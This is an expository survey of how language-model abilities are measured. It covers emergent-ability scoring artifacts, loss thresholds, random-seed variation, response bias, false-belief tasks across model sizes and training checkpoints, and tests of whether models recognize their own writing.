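Language models' results, like children's, can depend heavily on the version of a test. They can also depend on how researchers score the answers. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether some abilities appear suddenly as models grow or only seem to because of the scoring. This matters for a ladder because a sudden rise from chance, the score that guessing would earn, looks like a clear step in development.

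### Abilities that small models lack

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. As models grow, scores on such an ability stay near chance and then climb steeply. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models could hardly add three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion. On MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better. The paper also lists a form of self-knowledge as emergent. A model's estimate of the probability that its own proposed answer was true predicted its successes better than standard methods did, but only at the largest size tested, 52 billion parameters.

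The size at which an ability appears depends on the model family and how it was trained. Wei and colleagues themselves noted 14 tasks on which a model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance but GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model from Meta later outscored the largest GPT-3 on MMLU.

Some of the jumps may also reflect general ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the argument that larger models are better at using examples in a prompt and, after post-training, at following instructions.

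### How exact scoring produces a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the score. Suppose an answer has ten steps, such as the digits of a long sum, and a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the model's answer is marked correct with probability *p*¹⁰.

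| Chance that one step is right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that the whole answer is right | Chance of no perfect answer in 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50 | 5 | .001 | 91% |
| .60 | 4 | .006 | 55% |
| .70 | 3 | .03 | 6% |
| .80 | 2 | .11 | almost 0 |
| .90 | 1 | .35 | almost 0 |
| .95 | 0.5 | .60 | almost 0 |

If each row is a larger model, the average number of wrong steps falls in a straight line through the fifth row. The exact-match score from the same answers barely changes over the first three rows and then rises sharply. Longer answers make this curve steeper. With only two steps, increasing per-step accuracy from .50 to .90 would raise the exact-match score from .25 to .81, which would not look like a sudden jump from zero.

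Multiple-choice questions can also produce a jump. A model usually earns a point if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other, so a small increase in that probability can change its score on a question from zero to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which an underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size but researchers record only whether it exceeds a threshold. If all the questions are about equally hard, models start passing nearly all of them at about the same size.

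Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Scores for exact match jumped suddenly with size on the longer answers. The researchers then rescored the same answers by *token edit distance*, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) one would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer. On that score, the models improved smoothly with size. The researchers also made image classifiers that improved gradually seem to acquire an ability suddenly, by giving a point only for labeling several images correctly in a row.

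They also found that over 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under exact match or multiple-choice scoring. This is weaker evidence than the rescored sums, because if most tasks use one of those two scores, most jumps will appear under them anyway. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match can hide gradual gains, though they thought this was at best part of the explanation.

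Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that language models can't have emergent abilities, only that some reported cases were artifacts.

### Scores of zero

A model with a success rate of one in a thousand will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, as the last column of the table shows. Researchers would need about 3,000 questions for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one success. With a short test, they could easily conclude that a small model lacks an ability that it has in a weak form. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the GPT-3 models many more sums, even the smallest got some exactly right.

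Another solution is to test the model on each question many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sampled answers until one was correct, up to about 100,000 attempts, and estimated the success rate by dividing successes by attempts. They found that small models an ordinary test would score as zero had success rates of around one in 100,000, and that these rates rose steadily with model size. Before training a 2.4-billion-parameter model, they predicted its score on a programming test almost exactly by extrapolating from smaller models.

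This method works only where guessing scores no points. On a four-option test, a model that knows 1 percent of the answers and guesses the rest will score 25.75 percent on average, and researchers would need tens of thousands of questions to tell it reliably from a model that knows none. An exact-match test with enough questions could detect an ability at a model size where a multiple-choice test shows nothing. Tests with different chance levels can thus suggest an order of development that doesn't exist, as with the children's tasks that Perner criticized.

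### When only the whole answer is useful

Hu and colleagues accept that better resolution reveals hidden progress, but they object to replacing the score. People may want to know whether a program runs, and a smooth rise in partly correct programs does not explain why the share that run rises so suddenly. Quanta Magazine also reported that other scientists thought Schaeffer and colleagues' work did not fully rule out the idea of emergence.

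A small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it has an even chance of completing *H* steps without an error when *p* to the power *H* equals one half. *H* is about 69 steps when *p* is .99 and about 693 when *p* is .999. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that progress measured on single steps can look slow even as the length of task a model can finish grows exponentially. The relation is approximate, since models' accuracy changes over a long task and they sometimes correct their own mistakes.

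So exact match is the right score for a rung that requires the whole answer to be correct, and a jump on it can be a real change in what the model can be used for. But the jump does not show when the model started to learn the skill or whether the learning was sudden.

### Thresholds in training loss

A model's *training loss* measures how badly it predicts text. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. An average loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11 percent.

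Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and compared their scores on 12 tests. Models with equal loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four (two exams and two sets of math problems), models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reported a similar result in small models trained on number sequences, where an ability usually appeared at about the same loss regardless of model size.

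Du and colleagues also checked whether the scoring had created the threshold. The probability that models gave to the right option is a continuous score, but on the two exams it also stayed flat until the loss fell to the same threshold. Another continuous score, the *Brier score*, improved earlier. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. A model that picks one of four options at random and is certain of it averages 1.5. If it gives every option a probability of one quarter, it scores (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less overconfident, without learning any answers. The models' Brier scores were no better than 0.75 until the models reached the threshold.

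Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps on some multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score. But the Brier score can improve smoothly through a long stretch in which a model only becomes less overconfident, which weakens this result.

Loss is therefore a better measure of development than the number of parameters for comparing models within a family. It is less useful across families because it also depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens.

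### Copies that differ only by luck

Researchers usually train one copy of a model at each size, but the result depends partly on the *random seed*, a number that determines details such as the parameters' starting values. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks from 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the copies split into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

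As the networks grew, the share of successful copies and the average score rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success at one size. Someone who trained a single copy of each size would probably see a jump too, but where it came would depend on luck. Zhao and colleagues did find real minimums. Successful copies appeared only once the networks had at least three layers or two attention heads per layer, both well below the size at which most copies succeeded.

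Averages can hide this split. In a test of English grammar, three-layer networks scored around 70 percent. Most six-layer copies scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they had learned a different rule. The average of the six-layer copies would describe hardly any of them. Random variation can also make the average fall as models grow. In a counting task, wider networks sometimes did worse on average, although the average among successful copies kept rising. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes tests on which larger models do worse or show no trend, and random variation may explain some of these results.

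The split also persisted under continuous scores, so exact-match scoring had not caused it. But in Zhao and colleagues' experiment with MMLU, much of the split came from the question format. They reset the top of an existing model with half a billion parameters and retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with exam questions. When the questions made up 10 percent of the mix, one group of copies scored near zero because they didn't give a valid option, while the other group scored at least 25 percent. A jump from 0 to 25 percent on this test shows only that a model has learned to give a valid option, because it can then score 25 percent by guessing.

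The copies' training losses formed a single cluster even though their MMLU scores formed two, so loss can't fully determine whether a model has an ability. Du and colleagues found a close relation between loss and ability, but their models differed in size and amount of training, so they did not test how much luck matters when both are fixed.

### Smooth scores and sudden changes

A model's score can rise smoothly even if the ability being tested doesn't, because the score may give credit for something easier. Someone who adds long numbers without ever carrying gets the last digit right every time and the others about half the time. So if researchers score a model digit by digit, its score can rise steadily before it starts learning to carry.

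A model's average score can also rise almost smoothly when it learns many small skills suddenly but at different times. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for sudden changes in single skills, using checkpoints from five sizes of Pythia (14 to 410 million parameters), with ten training runs per size, each from a different random seed. In one task, the model had to continue a sequence by repeating what had followed the same symbol earlier. The probability it gave to the right token stayed very small for much of training and then rose abruptly between two neighboring checkpoints. Larger models made this jump earlier on average. All ten runs made it at each of the two largest sizes, but some runs of smaller models never did.

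A jump in probability can mislead, even though probability is a continuous score. Under the Rasch model, as ability rises steadily from three points below a task's difficulty to three points above it, the chance of passing rises from 5 to 95 percent, with most of the increase in the middle. Baherwani and colleagues have better evidence than the shape of the curve, because they examined what had changed inside the network. A model's *attention heads* determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it, the earlier checkpoint could do most of what the later one did. The tasks were elementary and the models small, so it is unclear whether more complex abilities also develop this way.

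*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a different score, a different subset of the questions and a different prompt, and whether a mechanism in the network explains it. The first three checks are easy to run, but few claims about self-knowledge will pass the last one soon.

Continuous scores still help with forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a project in which scores based on the probability of the right answer made results on five benchmarks over 80 percent predictable, using 0.01 percent of the computing power needed for the full-size models.

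### Response bias

A model can also seem to gain an ability because it starts answering "yes" more often. Suppose researchers ask each of three models "Do you know the answer to this?" about 100 questions it can answer and 100 it can't. A "yes" to a question the model can answer is a *hit*, and a "yes" to one it can't is a *false alarm*.

| Model | Hits | False alarms | Correct overall | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
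|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 16 | 57.5% | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Large, says "yes" more readily | 84 | 69 | 57.5% | 0.5 | −0.75 |
| Large, knows itself better | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |

One of the two large models is no better than the small model at telling what it knows from what it doesn't, yet a score based on hits alone shows the same jump in self-knowledge for both, from 31 to 84.

*Signal-detection theory* separates the two kinds of change. It assumes that a model has more or less evidence for "yes" on each question and says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity* is how well the evidence distinguishes the two kinds of question, and the *criterion* is where the threshold lies. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the formulas are

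*d′* = z(H) − z(F)

*c* = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve: z(.16) is about −1, z(.50) is 0 and z(.84) is about 1. A positive *c* means that the model is reluctant to say "yes".

Overall accuracy reveals the bias here only because the models can answer half the questions. If they could answer 90 percent, the small model would be right 36 percent of the time and the yes-prone one 79 percent, even though their sensitivity is the same. Subtracting false alarms from hits is a better quick correction, though the result still changes somewhat with the criterion.

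Such differences are common in real models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models on a test of when to use a software tool. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 65 percent, but one rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time, often when it shouldn't have. The study then tested 44 open models with yes-or-no questions about whether an action would help, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. Within a family, sensitivity generally rose with size. The criterion had no overall relation to size, and of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one leaned toward yes and the other toward no. Comparing hit rates between two such models could therefore suggest growth or decline even if their sensitivity were the same.

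Dong and colleagues also deliberately changed the criterion by adding a pattern to the models' internal activity. One Mistral model's tool use rose from 37 to 55 percent of cases, while its accuracy fell by three points. The same problem can arise in experiments that test whether a model notices a concept researchers have added to its internal activity, because the intervention itself may make the model more likely to answer "yes".

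A model may also prefer one answer word regardless of the question. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in surveys of people, the tendency to agree with any statement has an estimated effect of about 10 percent. Researchers can check a model for such a preference by also asking the question in reverse, so that "no" means what "yes" meant before. When Dong and colleagues did this with 16 models, four had seemed reluctant to approve an action mostly because they preferred the word "No". The other 12 were reluctant however the question was worded.

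Response bias can hide an ability as well as imitate one. In a pilot study by Laubrock, four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written the AI messages, yet they labeled at most 7 and 14 percent of their own messages as AI, respectively. The models also rated their confidence, and by these ratings Claude Opus 4.6 judged a random AI message more likely to be AI than a random human one 69 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the prompt. It could tell the messages apart fairly well, but its hit rate didn't show this because it was very reluctant to say "AI". The smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, ranked such pairs correctly only 20 to 34 percent of the time. A reluctance to say "AI" can't explain a result below 50 percent, because it would affect human and AI messages alike, so that model was treating signs of human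 writing as signs of AI.

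## False-belief tasks across model sizes and training

The closest thing so far to a developmental study of language models uses a version of the Maxi task. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) followed models of several sizes through training to see when they began to take a character's mistaken belief into account. They also tested whether the models could track the facts of a story, which a reader presumably must do before working out what its characters believe.

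### The passages and the score

In one of 12 stories that Sean Trott's group wrote in 2023, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes back wanting the wine, and the passage breaks off at "David thinks the wine is in the". In another version, David watches Marta move the wine, so his belief is true. Each version also has an alternative ending, "David goes to get the wine from the", that only implies what he believes. Varying the character's belief, the ending and the order in which the text mentions the two places gives 192 passages.

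The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the original place (the garage) and the new place (the fridge) as the next word, so the models did not have to answer a question. The original place should be more probable when David's belief is false, and the new place when it is true. Chance is 50 percent.

This method suits models without post-training, which may not respond sensibly to questions. But response bias can affect the results. A model that always preferred the original place would get every false-belief passage right and every true-belief passage wrong.

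### Size and the amount of training text

Rivière and colleagues tested four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and three sizes of Olmo 2, with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The Olmo 2 models were trained on 4 to 5 trillion tokens, more than ten times Pythia's 300 billion.

Pythia's overall accuracy stayed at chance at every size. The smallest Olmo 2 model gained little from training much longer than Pythia, and the two larger ones improved only late in pretraining. Size therefore seems to help only when a model also trains on enough text. The two families learned from different text, so comparing them isn't enough to establish this. The Olmo 2 checkpoints are better evidence because the larger models also did poorly earlier in training.

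In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested Olmo 2 checkpoints on the same passages. The 7-billion-parameter model scored above 80 percent on a grammar test within 25 billion training tokens, but it took at least 300 billion, about where Pythia's training ends, to score consistently above chance on the belief passages.

The largest Pythia model scored at chance overall but favored the new place. Averaged over training, it was right on 34 percent of false-belief passages and 64 percent of true-belief passages, which means it chose the new place about 65 percent of the time, whatever David had seen. Three-year-olds make a similar mistake when asked where Maxi will look for his chocolate.

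### The effect of "thinks"

Rivière and colleagues found that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did clearly better than chance on false-belief passages only when the ending contained "thinks". Kouwenhoven and colleagues report scores for the end of pretraining and include a 32-billion-parameter model. The first four rows of the table give the percentage correct, each out of 48 passages. The last two rows give the sensitivity (*d′*) calculated from those percentages, counting a choice of the original place as a "yes".

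| Passages | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| False belief, "thinks" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
| *d′*, "goes to get" | 0.1 | – | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| *d′*, "thinks" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

Between 7 and 13 billion parameters, accuracy on passages with "thinks" rises from 56 to 94 percent for false beliefs but falls from 69 to 19 percent for true beliefs. Sensitivity doesn't change, so the larger model is no better at telling the two situations apart; it chooses the original place far more often after "thinks". A researcher who used only the false-belief passages with "thinks" would see steady growth from 29 to 98 percent.

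With "goes to get", the same increase in size brought a real gain. The 7-billion-parameter model chose the new place in 94 of 96 passages, which is too one-sided for a useful estimate of sensitivity. The 13-billion-parameter model distinguished true from false beliefs fairly well, and better than it did with "thinks", even though its score of 54 percent on false beliefs looks like guessing. At 32 billion parameters, sensitivity was about the same with either ending, and the verb mostly changed which place the model preferred. These estimates are rough because all the passages come from 12 stories.

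Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the pattern extends beyond Olmo 2. Across 17 models from six families, larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. They and Trott's group suggest that the cause is how people use the verb "think". Someone who says "David thinks the wine is in the garage" often implies that it isn't, because otherwise "knows" would be more natural. A model could learn this association from text and apply it even when the story makes clear that David is right.

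In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) analyzed answers from 613 people who had each read one passage, and found that "thinks" also made people more likely to choose the original place. The effect's size was near the middle of the range for the models they tested. So the preference is partly a normal inference from language, although larger models tended to show it more strongly.

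Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested the verb's influence by altering the internal activity of the post-trained 7-billion-parameter model. They calculated the average difference in activity between the "thinks" and "goes to get" versions of the same passages. For each story tested, they used only the other 11 stories in this calculation, so the difference couldn't carry information about that story. Adding the difference while the model read "goes to get" passages raised its accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones. Subtracting it from "thinks" passages improved accuracy on true beliefs. This is good evidence that what the model has learned about the verb drives its answers.

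### Forty-one finished models

Trott and colleagues ran the passages on 41 finished models from five families. In 14 of them, the probabilities reliably shifted in the right direction with the character's belief. The models averaged 56.4 percent accuracy, and the best reached 74.5 percent, compared with 82.7 percent for people. Accuracy was about eight percentage points higher for each tenfold increase in parameters.

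Performance was only loosely related to model size. The 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 did best, ahead of the 32-billion version. In Kouwenhoven and colleagues' data, however, the larger model averages 73 percent across the four kinds of passage and the smaller one 64 percent. The studies tested different stages of training and calculated probabilities slightly differently, and such details evidently affect how two neighboring sizes rank. In a supplementary test of seven more models, including several with about 70 billion parameters, the best score was 73.4 percent.

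Neither the amount of training text nor post-training reliably predicted accuracy across the 41 models, though both seemed to matter when researchers followed individual models. Post-training clearly improved the 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 on false-belief passages without "thinks", where it had been less accurate. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that post-training mostly had little effect on true beliefs, so this looks like better discrimination between true and false beliefs and not just a stronger preference for the original place. But in their larger sample, training models to follow instructions improved accuracy on these passages, while training them to reason reduced it.

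### Facts of the story as a precondition

Rivière and colleagues expected a model to track where things are before it could track what people believe about them. They added sentences such as "At the end of the story, the wine was in the" and "The person who moved the wine to the fridge was" to the same passages. The 13-billion-parameter model learned to complete the sentences about location earlier in training than the belief passages, and it remained better at them. It had to give the original place for the start of the story and the new place for the end, so a fixed preference for one place can't explain its success.

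The results for location therefore fit the expected order. This doesn't show that the later ability depends on the earlier one, since the story states the locations outright and sentences about them may be easier.

The results on questions about people are less encouraging. The model usually said correctly that Marta had moved the wine to the fridge, but it also tended to say that she had put it in the garage, when David had. This preference for Marta lasted throughout pretraining. A model that always named Marta would score perfectly on the fridge question, so the high score there is weak evidence that the model knew who had done what.

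If knowing who put the wine in the garage were a precondition, a model that fails this question shouldn't be able to work out David's belief. The model may predict where David will look from cues that don't require this fact, such as his absence and the word "thinks". Or it may have the information but fail to use it in this kind of sentence.

Another test replaced David's name with Marta's in the final sentence. Marta moved the wine herself, so she always knows where it is. Yet when the sentence said where Marta "thinks" the wine is, the model favored the garage, its original place. The verb changed the odds of that answer about ninefold. Whether David had seen the move also changed them, by a factor of about 2.5, although the sentence wasn't about him. So the model was poor at telling David's beliefs from Marta's, even at the stage when it scored best on David's false beliefs.

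### What the checkpoints add

Rivière and colleagues compared checkpoints of the same model, which differ only in how much training the model has had, and found that the amount of training text mattered. This effect was not detected in the comparison of 41 models. Checkpoints can also show which scores change together. Late in the 13-billion-parameter model's pretraining, accuracy on true beliefs with "thinks" fell suddenly just as accuracy on false beliefs without "thinks" rose. In both cases the model was choosing the original place more often, so part of the apparent new ability is probably a stronger preference for that answer.

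Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested every available checkpoint from the main pretraining stage of the 7-billion-parameter model and found that scores also varied considerably between checkpoints. A comparison of finished models uses only one checkpoint from each, so it might have given a different result if training had stopped a little earlier.

Neither study repeated training with different random seeds, so luck could explain some of the differences between sizes. Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked Olmo 2's training data and found none of the 192 passages. But the stories follow the familiar Sally-Anne pattern, which a model could have learned without seeing these examples. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest training models on text with such stories removed. That would be a much stronger test than more checkpoints from the same run.

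### Beliefs, photographs and computer code

Even a model that handled all four kinds of passage might not be reasoning about minds in particular. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) compared belief stories with stories about photographs. A photographer takes a picture of a food truck, the truck moves to another street, and the model has to identify the truck's location in the photograph. They also used short computer programs in which a copied list keeps its old value after the original changes.

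In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a post-trained model with about 14 billion parameters, largely the same attention heads registered that a belief, a photograph or a program's copied list was out of date. The researchers changed the activity of 22 of these heads. A change calculated from the photograph stories shifted the model's answers about beliefs as much as a change calculated from the belief stories. A change calculated from the programs had about three quarters of that effect.

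The false-belief rung may therefore measure a general ability to tell outdated information from current information. That ability is useful, but calling it an understanding of minds would be misleading. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may also have mechanisms specific to beliefs that their method didn't find.

### Newer and larger models

Large commercial models make almost no mistakes on simple false-belief stories. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) describes a game in which players put objects into containers and sometimes leave the room. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had to say in one word what a teammate believed was in a container after missing a swap. Their average accuracy was 99.7 percent. GPT-4o was always right, but the smaller GPT-4o Mini was right only 16 percent of the time, and it named the real contents whenever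 it was wrong.

Ackerman scored this question only when the teammate was wrong, so a preference for outdated answers would have gone unnoticed. But Ackerman also asked the models whether the teammate knew for certain what was in the container. Always giving the same answer to that question would score only 50 percent. The six models averaged 95 percent, so they clearly kept track of what the teammate had seen.

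When models were asked whether they themselves knew, the average fell to 61.5 percent, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.5 percent. Ackerman compares this to Rohwer and colleagues' finding that children are slow to recognize their own partial ignorance. But the story describes the swap that an ignorant teammate missed, whereas when the model's own character is ignorant, the story mentions only that the character left while others stayed, and the model has to infer that something might have changed. This difference, rather than any special difficulty with self-knowledge, may explain the gap.

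In the main version of Ackerman's game, models had to ask a teammate for help when they lacked information. Without written reasoning, they did so no better than chance, but several recent models matched people when they could reason in writing first. In a control experiment, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, including a reminder that things can happen while someone is out of the room. Six of the seven models tested then chose correctly every time.

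Newer models can also act to give characters specified beliefs. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), models tried to do this by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80 percent of tasks, more than a sample of 40 people recruited online. Every model succeeded more often at producing true beliefs than false ones, the reverse of the larger Olmo 2 models' results on passages with "thinks". Producing a false belief takes extra planning because the model has to keep the character from seeing something. The order of true and false beliefs on a developmental ladder will therefore depend on the task.

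Current models still fall short of a perfect score on harder questions. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) reports results on a test of higher-order theory of mind, which includes beliefs about other people's beliefs. GPT-6 Sol scored 59.4 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59.1 percent when prompted to reason step by step. A more structured prompting method raised both to about 71 percent and raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45.6 to 72.3 percent, moving it from last to first of the three. Even among the newest models, rankings on this test can depend on the prompting method.

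## Mirror tests for language models

A language model has no body to mark, so researchers have adapted the mark test in two ways. Some show a model a text and ask whether the model wrote it. Others let a model control a simulated body that it can see only in a mirror.

### A mirror made of text

A mirror shows viewers their own movements as they happen. Oktar, Okur and Turkan (2020) proposed, but did not build, an equivalent for chatbots. A chatbot would converse with another program, then with a copy of itself, and then with a channel that returns each of its messages word for word. It would have to work out on its own which of these it was talking to. They matched the stages to Rochat's levels, with level 1 corresponding to noticing that the messages are copies and level 3 to realizing that one is talking to oneself.

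Echoing a modern model's messages back to it would be a poor test, because anyone who reads the conversation can see the repetition. It would be better to have the model talk to a copy of itself. If both choose their words with some randomness, their answers will differ, and the model will have to recognize its own way of writing.

The tests that researchers have run use finished texts, which are more like old photographs than mirrors because they don't respond to what the model does. The model usually has no memory of writing the text, so it can only judge whether it wrote it from the text itself.

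### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

The early results conflicted. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that GPT-4 could tell its own writing from a person's, and that models that recognized their own text also tended to prefer it. The same year, Tim Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition. According to Lindsey, models in their tests chose the answer they considered best, whoever had written it. Rudolf Laine and colleagues had mixed results, with some models scoring clearly above chance.

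In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and another 100 of about 500 words. Every model then read all 1,000 texts of each length and answered "Did you generate this text?"

Each model had written only a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would have been right 90 percent of the time. The ten models averaged 82.1 percent accuracy on the short texts and 72.3 percent on the long ones. Bai and colleagues concluded that models consistently fail to recognize themselves.

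These averages are weak evidence for that conclusion. Suppose a model says "yes" to 50 of its own 100 texts and to 90 of the other 900. It is five times as likely to claim a text it wrote as one it didn't, yet it scores only 86 percent, which is worse than always saying "no". The drop on long texts doesn't show that recognition got worse either, because a model that only guesses also scores lower when it says "yes" more often. It will score 82 percent if it says "yes" 10 percent of the time, but about 72 percent if it says "yes" 22 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone could account for much of the change, since it claimed few short texts but nearly all the long ones.

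The *F1 score* is better evidence because it is high only if a model claims most of its own texts and few of the others. The model in the example would score 42 percent, and one that claimed every text would score 18 percent. All ten real models scored below 30 percent. But four of them, including GPT-5, almost never answered "yes", so the test can't show whether they were unable to recognize their own texts or reluctant to claim them. GPT-5 once reasoned that it should answer "no" because claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". Bai and colleagues add that companies may have trained their models not to claim authorship.

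The models also had to pick the author from a list of all ten. They were right between 10 and 11 percent of the time at both lengths, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. On the long texts, 97.7 percent of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40 percent of the texts. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it would have scored perfectly on a test of only its own texts.

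Some models wrote out their reasoning, in which they often treated GPT and Claude as the best models and credited them with the best writing. This task also requires knowledge that has little to do with recognizing oneself. GPT-5's training data came from before its release, so it dismissed "gpt-5" as a name that couldn't be real. It also attributed a text by Gemini to Claude because of the phrase "not merely", which Gemini uses more than any other model in the study. When asked who they were, nine of the ten models always gave the right family, while GLM-4.5 called itself Claude half the time.

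### Claiming the better text

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They tested 21 models on summaries, conversations, answers to safety questions and computer code. In one format, a model saw two answers to the same request and had to pick out its own. In the other, it saw a single answer and had to decide whether that answer was its own. They weighted a model's own texts and other models' texts equally, so always giving the same answer would score 50 percent.

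When given two answers to compare, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 were right at least about 80 percent of the time on all four kinds of text. Some weaker models were reliably wrong, which suggests that they could tell the answers apart but identified the wrong one as their own. When given a single answer, most models scored close to chance.

When St. Amand and colleagues asked models which answer was better instead of which was their own, the models' choices followed much the same pattern. Differences in how often a model preferred its own answers explained 61 to 89 percent of the differences in recognition, depending on the kind of text.

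This habit could easily create a false developmental step. If ten models all agreed on which of two texts was better and always claimed the better one, the best writer would seem to recognize its own work every time and the worst writer never would, with the others spread evenly between them. Scores would rise steadily with ability although no model recognized anything. In the real data, accuracy with two answers did rise with a model's *Arena rating*, which comes from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with correlations from .58 to .80.

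St. Amand and colleagues therefore estimated how each model would do against another with the same rating:

| Model | Choosing between two answers | Judging one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 64% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 62% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 72% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 51% |
| Average of all rated models | 60% | 54% |

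Most models remain above chance, so differences in quality don't fully explain the results. But the Llama models no longer improve with size, and with two answers, the largest does worst. The estimate for the smallest is uncertain because every other rated model has a higher rating, which leaves no similarly rated model to compare it with.

Even equal ratings don't rule out preference as an explanation, because the ratings reflect people's taste. A model may favor its own style more than people do. It would then choose its own text over an equally rated model's more often than chance, without recognizing the text as its own.

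### Style and self

People can recognize their own handwriting in a note they don't remember writing, and in doing so they learn something true about themselves. A model that recognizes its own style has some self-knowledge in the same sense. But a friend may know the handwriting just as well, so style alone doesn't give the writer privileged access.

A model that correctly claims authorship may only have learned which style to call its own. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, to claim a Qwen model's texts as its own. When GPT-OSS later ranked answers by quality, it placed the Qwen model's answers an average of 1.14 places higher than it had before the training. Epstein similarly trained pigeons to peck at marks on their bodies, but they did not show the wider changes that Gallup expected from self-recognition.

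To test for privileged access, researchers could ask a second model, equally familiar with the first model's writing, to identify the same texts. If the first model did better, its advantage would have to come from more than a publicly recognizable style. St. Amand and colleagues asked models only about their own authorship, so their study does not include this comparison.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) used entropy as an implicit measure. Entropy is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on a few possible next words. Five models read answers to the same 20 requests, and each had the lowest entropy when reading its own answers. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size up to about 70 billion.

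In saved versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the effect was absent before post-training. After the model was trained to imitate example responses, the effect appeared only when the text was in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended it to text elsewhere.

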